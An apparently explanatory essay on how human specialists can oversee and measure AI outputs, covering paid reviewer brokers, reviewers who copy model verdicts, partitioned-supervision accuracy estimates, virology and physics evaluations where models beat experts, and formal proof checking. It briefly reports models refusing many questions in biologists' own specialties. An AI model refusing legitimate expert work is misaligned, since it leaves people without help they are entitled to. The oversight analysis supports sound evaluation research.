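AI companies often hire specialists through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Pay can be $150 an hour or more. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

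That averages about $133 per contractor per day, less than one hour's pay at $150. Most of these people must therefore work short hours, earn much less than the top rate, or both.

Paying specialists solves some of the problems of relying on volunteers. A developer can ask paid specialists to work on dull cases, meet a deadline and keep users' conversations confidential. It can also recruit more of them quickly if the profession is large. But Bianet describes the work as precarious and says even highly qualified people are treated as expendable. Many of them have lost jobs, can't find enough work or have recently finished an advanced degree and face a poor job market. A fly specialist with a secure museum post and a backlog of specimens has much less reason to sign up.

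Brokers also have to find out what applicants know. Mercor became known for using AI to interview them. This may work well for contract law or programming, where the model is reliable enough to generate good questions and detect bad answers. On a rare genus of flies, the interviewing model has the same gaps as the model being checked, so it may rate an applicant who bluffs well above a specialist who admits to being unsure.

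Very narrow fields offer too little work to interest anyone. If questions about a genus of flies come up ten times a year and each review takes ten minutes, a specialist paid $150 an hour would earn $250 a year. Testing that person on 140 answers, about the number needed to tell a good specialist from a mediocre one, would cost $3,500.

A developer could instead pay specialists a retainer, a fixed fee for being available. Paying two people in each of 1,000 narrow fields for 40 hours a year at $150 an hour would cost $12 million a year, about what Mercor pays out in three days. Finding 2,000 suitable people and persuading them to take part would probably be a bigger obstacle than the budget.

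### Reviewers who use AI

Paid reviewers may also use AI to do their work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises a September report by 404 Media, a technology news site, which found that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. OpenAI has thousands of such contractors, and the few dismissals don't show how common the practice is, because they include only people who were caught.

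A few such reviewers can undermine a panel. Suppose three specialists each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right about 97% of the time. If two of them instead paste in the verdict of the same model, which is right 80% of the time, their votes always agree. The third specialist can then never change the result, and the panel is right only 80% of the time.

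The result could be worse if the same model wrote the answer and supplied the verdict, because whatever caused an error in the answer may also cause the model to approve it. The developer would then train the next model on that approval.

Unpaid contributors do this too when they have a reason for contributing other than interest. A user in *What is this* had seen students accept the computer's suggestion for a photograph and paste in a description of that species, even when it didn't match the picture. A grade for completing an assignment may create the same temptation as a fee for each verdict.

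Developers can reduce the temptation to copy a model's answers by paying reviewers for their time instead of per verdict. They can also mix in test cases that common models are known to get wrong. A reviewer who repeatedly gives the models' wrong answer is either copying or shares their misconception, and in both cases shouldn't be judging that subject. Developers can also ask for evidence that takes work to produce, such as the page of a monograph or the feature in a photograph that rules out a similar species.

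A specialist may sensibly use AI to find a paper or translate an old description, so a complete ban would go too far. The developer mainly needs to know that the specialist read the evidence and reached the verdict themselves.

### Why specialists may refuse

The Star describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own jobs, and those of their colleagues, obsolete. A specialist who believes this may still accept the work. If one lawyer in a profession of a million refuses, the broker will hire another, so the lawyer loses the fee without protecting anyone's job.

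If a field has only five experts and one refuses, the developer may lose a fifth of the world's expertise on the subject. The five probably know each other and could agree on a common position. Narrow specialists therefore have much more bargaining power than lawyers, although they may never have had reason to use it.

They may also have less to lose financially. Nobody pays the insect taxonomist on iNaturalist for identifications, but a model that made them could take away the recognition and conversations that made the hobby worthwhile. Other specialists have far more records than they can look at and might be glad to let a model identify the common species.

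Specialists may be more willing to help if the developer promises to use their verdicts only to measure errors, not to train the model. Someone who won't help to build their own replacement may still want the public to know how often the current model is wrong. The developer would have to write this promise into the contract and store these verdicts separately from any used for training. Because it couldn't use them to correct the model, it should offer a separate contract to specialists who are happy to allow both uses.

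Some specialists may prefer other rewards to a fee. The taxonomist on iNaturalist thought some researchers would keep contributing if doing so improved data they used themselves. A developer could let specialists publish the errors they find under their own names, or give them the corrected data. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that institutions could give experts time to identify records. A developer could pay a museum for part of a curator's time, so that checking outputs counted as part of the job.

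### Who the reviewers answer to

Knowing Machines' *If not them us* contrasts two ways of correcting AI. Technology companies collect human feedback privately, from people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. On iNaturalist, the community corrects the computer-vision model's mistakes in public, where anyone can see who identified a beetle, read the reason and disagree.

Secrecy does little harm if a company only wants to find and fix errors, because it then has good reason to listen to its reviewers. Secrecy matters much more if the company also uses their verdicts to tell the public that a model is safe or accurate. A reviewer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to point out that a published error rate leaves out the difficult cases. A contractor whose work can end at any time may also hesitate to keep reporting unwelcome results.

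For a published error rate to be independent, someone outside the company should draw the sample, because the company could choose easy questions. Reviewers should receive the same pay whatever they find, and the company should not be able to drop them for finding too many errors. They also need the right to publish their results after removing users' private details. The company can still pay for the work, preferably through a university, museum or other body that decides whom to hire.

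Some people will distrust the results. iNaturalist said Google.org expected it only to explore generative AI with the grant. Many users still doubted the organisation's motives because of the money, and an early, clear explanation might have prevented some of the damage.

### How many specialists it would take

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Use has grown since then, so 3 billion messages a day is a cautious round figure for all chatbots in late 2026.

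Suppose automatic checks flag only 0.1% of the replies, and three specialists each spend five minutes on every flagged reply. That makes 3 million cases and 750,000 hours of work a day. If each specialist can concentrate on this for four hours a day, it would take 187,500 specialists, more than six times as many people as Mercor pays. At $150 an hour, they would cost about $112 million a day, or $41 billion a year.

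Even this workforce would catch only a small share of the errors. If 5% of replies are wrong, there are 150 million wrong replies a day. Even if every flag were correct, the 3 million flagged replies would include only 2% of them.

Speeding up the reviews wouldn't necessarily help. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time for each application search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid. Naito describes the basic limit on human review as

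$$V \times L \leq C$$

where $V$ is the number of items that need review, $L$ is the time each one takes and $C$ is the reviewers' total available time. If the load $V \times L$ grows by a fraction $g$ each year while $C$ stays the same, and reviewers start with $s$ times the capacity they need, they will run out of time after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones this by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. An automated grader that could settle 95% of flagged cases would reduce the 187,500 specialists to about 9,400, but continued growth would eventually cancel out even that saving.

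Naito's theoretical model deals with places such as patent offices and journals, which have to consider whatever people submit. But a chatbot company can decide how many replies to flag, so its reviewers need never run out of time, though they would check a smaller share of the replies each year.

The totals also don't show the large differences between fields. Suppose only five people in the world can judge questions about one group of insects. Working four hours a day, with three of them on each case, they could handle 80 flagged cases a day. At a flag rate of 0.1%, that would cover a subject that comes up in 80,000 messages a day, or one message in 37,500. Most very narrow subjects probably come up far less often.

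But these people have other jobs. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that experts could usefully give iNaturalist 30 minutes a day, a week or a month. If each of the five gave half an hour a week, they could handle ten flagged cases a week. That would still be enough for a genus of flies, but not for a disease that few doctors have seen and thousands of worried people ask about. Shortages are therefore likely to be worst in subjects with few specialists and many questions.

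The table compares the work of intercepting errors with the work of measuring them. It assumes five minutes per review, an error rate of about 5% and, for measurement, one specialist per output.

| Task | Outputs to review | Specialists' time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept errors in 0.1% of 3 billion replies, with three specialists each | 3 million a day | 750,000 hours a day |
| Estimate one overall error rate to within one percentage point | 1,800 | 150 hours |
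| Estimate a separate rate for each of 1,000 specialisms to within one point | 1.8 million | 150,000 hours |
| Estimate the same 1,000 rates to within three points | 200,000 | 17,000 hours |

If traffic doubled, only the first row would change. The last two rows grow with the number of specialisms. Measuring all 1,000 specialisms to within one point would take a fifth of the time that interception takes in one day.

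A margin of error of three percentage points is enough to tell a subject where the model is wrong 5% of the time from one where it is wrong 20% of the time. Achieving that margin takes about 200 reviews, or 17 hours, for each specialism. If a developer repeated this for six new models a year and split the work among five specialists, each would spend about 20 hours a year on it, or less than half an hour a week. In the rarest fields, users won't ask 200 questions between one model and the next, so the specialists would also have to write most of the questions.

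## Outputs that no single specialist can judge

These estimates of specialists' time assume that somebody can judge each output. Some answers combine several fields, so a specialist in one field understands only part of the answer. Others stay within one field but may go beyond what the specialist knows about it.

### Learning from what specialists rule out

Suppose a model has to determine whether a patient's illness comes from the heart, lungs, blood or nerves. A cardiologist may be certain the heart is healthy without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from verdicts like the cardiologist's.

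Their method uses multiple-choice questions in which each of the $K$ options belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the developer knows the right answer. If the specialist says no, the developer has a complementary label, which rules out one option without identifying the right one.

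Let $A$ be the model's accuracy and $q$ the share of rejected options that the model avoided. When the model is right, it always avoids the rejected option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist has rejected one of the same $K-1$ at random, so the two coincide with probability $1/(K-1)$. Therefore

$$q = A + (1-A)\left(1-\frac{1}{K-1}\right) = \frac{A+K-2}{K-1}$$

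and solving for the accuracy gives

$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

If there are four options and the model avoids the rejected one 93% of the time, its accuracy is $3 \times 0.93 - 2 = 0.79$. The correction matters because a model that guessed at random would avoid the rejected option 75% of the time.

The choice of specialist has to be random too. If specialists volunteered the options they could most easily rule out, they would tend to reject ones that no sensible model would choose. A model that was right only half the time might then avoid every rejected option, and the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

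A rejection tells the developer less than a full answer does. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the developer needs more rejections than full answers by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

This is 3.5 with four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, and 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Ruling out one industry or disease in 16 gives little information about the other 15, and the formula multiplies any sampling error in $q$ by 15.

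Some specialists will say yes, however, and Yin and colleagues combine both kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. With four options, 1,000 questions should produce about 250 full answers and 750 rejections. If the model is right 80% of the time, the rejections are worth about 214 full answers, for a total of 464. Two yes-or-no verdicts are therefore worth nearly as much as one full answer, which perhaps no single specialist could have given. With 16 options, 1,000 verdicts are worth only about 76 full answers, and 63 of those come from specialists who said yes.

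### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues first tried the method on standard benchmarks, where they could compare their estimates with the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano got 78.0% right. The combined estimate, from 300 full answers and $K-1$ times as many rejections, also averaged 78.0%. An estimate from 300 rejections alone averaged 77%, but its standard deviation across runs was more than 12 percentage points. On GPQA, where they had only 120 full answers, the combined estimate was 65%, compared with 60% from the full key.

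They then tried two tasks that resemble the division of labour between specialists. A model sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries in one task and medical abstracts by type of disease in the other. The table gives the average estimate of the model's accuracy, with the typical standard deviation within a run.

| Task | Full answers only | Rejections only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
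| Industries, 496 reports | 19.4% (±7.1) | 10.8% (±16.5) | 18.0% (±6.5) |
| Industries, 3,269 reports | 21.7% (±2.9) | 26.6% (±5.9) | 22.6% (±2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (±1.0) | 68.8% (±1.1) | 69.7% (±0.7) |

Rejections alone were almost useless on the small set of financial reports, as the formula predicts when there are many options and the model is weak. Adding rejections to full answers always made the estimate more precise, though only slightly for the financial reports.

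Yin and colleagues also used the estimates, in place of true accuracy, to guide programs that automatically search for better ways of organising a model's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

The researchers used no real specialists and generated the verdicts from the answer keys, so their simulated cardiologist was always right about whether a case was a heart disease. A real one would sometimes be wrong, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. Suppose there are four options, the model is right 80% of the time, and specialists wrongly reject one in ten cases in their field but make no other mistakes. The accuracy estimated from rejections then falls to about 73%. A cardiologist is most likely to reject a heart disease they have never seen, so the error would probably be largest on rare diseases.

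A developer testing a single model could learn more from each specialist by asking about the model's own answer. If the model's answer is a heart problem, the developer asks the cardiologist whether that is right. One verdict per question then shows exactly which answers are wrong. If each question has $K$ options, asking about a random option reveals only $2/K$ of the model's errors, which is half of them with four options and an eighth with 16.

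But the developer can collect the random verdicts once and reuse them for every later model. In contrast, if a new model's answer names the lungs as the cause, that answer would need a new verdict from a lung specialist. Specialists also give the random verdicts without seeing the model's answer, so a persuasive answer cannot influence their judgement.

### When an answer has several parts

Most answers are not choices among options. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers can turn some open questions into such choices. When an online service fails, for instance, each engineer can say whether the fault lies in their own component. Yin and colleagues accept that complementary labels may make no sense for problems that can't be divided this way.

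Suppose a model writes a report arguing that a rare beetle is spreading north because winters are getting warmer. The report relies on identifications of museum specimens, climate records and a statistical analysis, and a developer can give each part to a different specialist. A serious error found by any one of them is enough to reject the report, so all of them have to approve it. If a report has five parts, each 95% likely to be right after its specialist has approved it, and the errors are independent, the whole report has only a 77% chance of being right.

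Some errors can be caught only by combining knowledge from different fields. Suppose an AI output reports a trend based on beetle collection records. The beetle specialist may know that collectors rarely visited the northern sites before 1990. The statistician knows that such a gap can create a false trend, but has no reason to suspect a gap in these records. Each then approves their own part of the output, even though the conclusion is wrong. To catch this, the developer could ask each specialist to list the assumptions about their subject that the other parts rely on, then show the lists to the other specialists.

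Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for research that AI writes inside AI companies. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. Somebody on the team has to understand each important aspect, but nobody has to understand them all. The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the overall design as well as its parts, so they might notice errors that fall between fields. If the team fails, work on that contribution stops until the team has fixed the problem.

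The same rule would suit an answer that spans several fields. Before accepting the beetle report, a developer could require a named person to vouch for each part, and another to vouch for how they fit together. If nobody can vouch for the fit, the developer should treat the conclusion as unchecked, even if every part has passed.

### When the model knows more than the specialist

Dividing the work among specialists doesn't help if the model outperforms them in their own fields, as it already does on some tests. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, wanted to know how much practical help models could give in a virus laboratory. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025.

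The test has 322 questions about problems such as why an experiment failed or what to do next, and about two thirds include a picture. SecureBio recruited 68 virologists to write the questions, partly by talking to people at a virology conference, which it found worked better than explaining the project by email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

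Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions matched to the areas they said they knew best. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and also found that o3 did about twice as well as experts on the questions without pictures.

Newer models have moved further ahead. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same. SecureBio's World Class Bio test has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53% on it, and the only specialist to do better had answered just two questions. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63%, not counting the questions it refused to answer.

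So a model can outscore specialists on rare knowledge as well as common knowledge, at least in a field with as large a literature as biology. The questions cover problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance, and in a real laboratory they would ask their colleagues, so a score of 22% does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own work. A few virologists agreed on the answer key, which suggests that a group of specialists could still set a standard that one specialist working alone could not meet.

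SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. When a model and a lone specialist disagree, both may be wrong. Suppose the model is right 52% of the time and the specialist 22%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the model is right 46% of the time, the specialist 12%, and neither 42%. In practice the same questions are probably hard for both, which makes it even more likely that neither is right. The developer should not simply side with the model, and has even less reason to side with the specialist.

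### Errors in the experts' own solutions

Physicists have faced this situation with problems they set themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, many of whom had adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. Without AI, a typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access, solved 49 of the 50 for less than three dollars each on average.

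At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the organisers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Each of these specialists had set the problem and knew the research behind it, so any sensible routing method would have chosen them. They still made errors that nobody noticed until a model disagreed. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, the wrong answer would have stayed in the key. This is probably rare, because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers, and a specialist and a model would usually reach the same wrong number only by making the same mistake in their method.

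Weaker models made some mistakes that would have been obvious to a specialist. One problem concerned a kind of black hole in four dimensions, but the closest published paper dealt with five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. Someone who knows the paper can spot this mistake without redoing the calculation. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case it took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the question had specified different data.

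### Why checking can be easier than answering

The physicists could still judge Astra's answers, even though they had got some of the problems wrong. They could compare each answer with their own and look for the step where the two diverged.

Checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anybody can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 is right. A fly specialist may not remember where somebody first described a species, but if a model names the paper and the page, the specialist can look it up. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so if a model writes that no species in a genus has red legs, a specialist needs only one red-legged specimen to show that it is wrong.

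The advantage disappears for claims that something does not exist. The specialist has to know every species in the genus to confirm that none has red legs. The same difficulty arose with the claim that Claude was the first to notice the repeats beside the viral enzyme, and this difficulty also makes omissions hard to check.

Experts can test practical advice by following it. A virologist who cannot tell whether a model has correctly explained a failed experiment can try its suggested fix and see whether the next attempt works. This may take weeks, but it requires less knowledge than diagnosing the failure. A success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment might have worked the second time anyway.

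Checking a long argument can take more effort than writing a new one, because the reader has to follow someone else's reasoning and test every step. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one. So a developer should not assume that a person or model able to answer a question can also find the flaw in a wrong answer.

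Chandra and colleagues deliberately asked for problems with answers that were simple to verify, but much of physics is harder to check. In their experience, current agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a simpler problem when the original proves too hard. They could not measure these weaknesses because there is no answer key for which problem a physicist should have worked on.

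### Giving the judge an AI assistant

When a specialist knows less than the model, a model might help them judge its output. A 2022 sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues made this look promising. On both of the trial's tasks, one of which was answering difficult exam questions, people using a chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did unaided.

Some of the participants' methods would be useful to any reviewer. They asked the chatbot for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer didn't influence them too early. They also asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether its answers contradicted each other.

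The trial was very small, though. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because that person had beaten the chatbot unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody can provide when the answer is unknown. They were overconfident too. On the exam questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

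Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that on the exam questions, people did worse when they sent the chatbot more than one message. This suggests that some of the improvement came from people simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know answers that the model gets wrong, so it will help less as models improve.

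They then ran two experiments of their own with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with very few speakers. In both, the model's initial answer was right three times out of four, and non-specialists judged it.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot. Their final answers were 71% accurate, which is lower than if they had always accepted the model's initial answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not clearly higher, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

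People had more time in the second experiment. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4 and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received lists, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answers. Freelancers with the lists were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

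The freelancers' research made them more confident in the model's answer, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. If an answer contains six true statements and one false one, someone who looks up the true ones may become more convinced of the conclusion, even though it depends on the false one.

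Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This could be luck in such a small group, but it is still a reason to let at least one reviewer work without the model.

### How good a judge has to be

Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard for a judge to improve on a good model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability $A$, and the judge can either keep its answer or switch to the other one. If the judge switches a share $w$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones, the final accuracy is

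$$A(1-r) + (1-A)w$$

The judge makes things better only if

$$r < w \cdot \frac{1-A}{A}$$

Suppose a judge catches half of a model's errors. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge can overrule up to 17% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. If the model is right 98% of the time, as Astra was on the physics problems, the limit is about 1%, so a specialist who wrongly overruled one right answer in 50 would make the results worse overall.

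The developer can avoid most of this harm by having a second specialist review each objection before anyone overrules the model. If the model is 98% accurate, the judge in the example would object to about 2% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. That makes roughly 30 objections in every 1,000 answers, ten of them justified, which is few enough to examine closely.

Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues used non-specialists and models much weaker than today's. A specialist knows more and may be quicker to notice the one false statement among six true ones. But a virologist who has heard that a model outscores every virologist on a test has a good reason to trust it, and that trust could make errors harder to notice.

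In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, three biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning the pre-release versions. The model's knowledge and reasoning impressed them, although it refused many questions in two of the biologists' own specialties. In one conversation, they described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in a follow-up study that had not yet been published.

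Unpublished work of this kind is a good way to test a model whose answers go beyond the specialist's knowledge. The specialist already has an answer that could not have been available to the model, and so can judge the model's answer without relying on its explanation. However, the assessment had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether specialists find more errors by questioning a model than by reading its answers.

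A fair experiment would give specialists real AI answers in their own field, some with errors that other specialists had confirmed. One group would judge the answers unaided, another would answer the questions before judging, and a third would also see a different model's strongest case against each answer. The researchers would have to compare all three groups with a policy of accepting every answer, which Recchia and colleagues found surprisingly hard to beat.

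### Outputs that a machine can check

For some outputs, a program can do most of the checking. Chandra and colleagues graded the physics problems by comparing numbers. The natural answer to many of the problems was a formula, but physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a model acting as grader might fail to recognise a correct one. The organisers therefore gave the models values to put into the formulas. One contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers specified the axion's speed, two possible masses and several other quantities, so that the models had to give two numbers.

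This makes the grading objective, but only if the question has one meaning. After the final runs, the organisers discovered that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number was defensible. They changed the answer key to accept the versions the models had used. A correct number also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, though sound reasoning is more likely when the answer is hard to guess.

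Programs can check a mathematical proof more thoroughly than a specialist can. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Chandra and colleagues list the "dying percolation conjecture" among the open problems that AI agents have solved, and cite a guide to its proof in Lean.

The conjecture concerns an endless grid of points in which each connection between neighbours is open with probability $p$. When $p$ is small, the open connections form only finite clusters. Above a critical value $p_c$, an infinite cluster appears. If $\theta(p)$ is the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster, the theorem is that

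$$\theta(p_c) = 0$$

in every dimension from two upwards. In other words, there is no infinite cluster at exactly the critical value.

Because Lean has checked the proof, mathematicians can rely on it without following the argument themselves. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement matches the intended conjecture.

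Suppose a small mistake in the definitions made every cluster finite. Then $\theta(p)$ would be zero for every $p$, and the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and someone summarising the result could still write that AI had settled the conjecture.

A specialist can guard against this by testing the definitions on easy cases. If every connection is open, the whole grid forms one infinite cluster, so $\theta(1)$ should equal 1. With the faulty definition it would be 0, and anyone who tried to prove the correct value in Lean would fail. Running several such tests takes much less time than reading a long proof, and different people can suggest different tests.

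Even this small task may need two specialists. A mathematician who has studied percolation for 20 years may not be able to read Lean, and a Lean expert may know nothing about percolation. The Lean expert could explain each definition in ordinary language, and the mathematician could say what should follow from it. A model could translate instead, but preferably not the one that wrote the formal statement, because it might describe the intended statement rather than the one it wrote and miss the same mistake again.

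Most rare subjects have no formal language for stating claims. Nobody can define the beetle *Hippodamia sinuata* precisely enough for Lean to prove that a photograph shows one. But a program can check parts of many answers about rare subjects, such as whether a cited paper exists, whether a DNA sequence matches the one in a database, or whether a column of measurements adds up. Running these checks first leaves the specialist the full ten minutes to identify the beetle.
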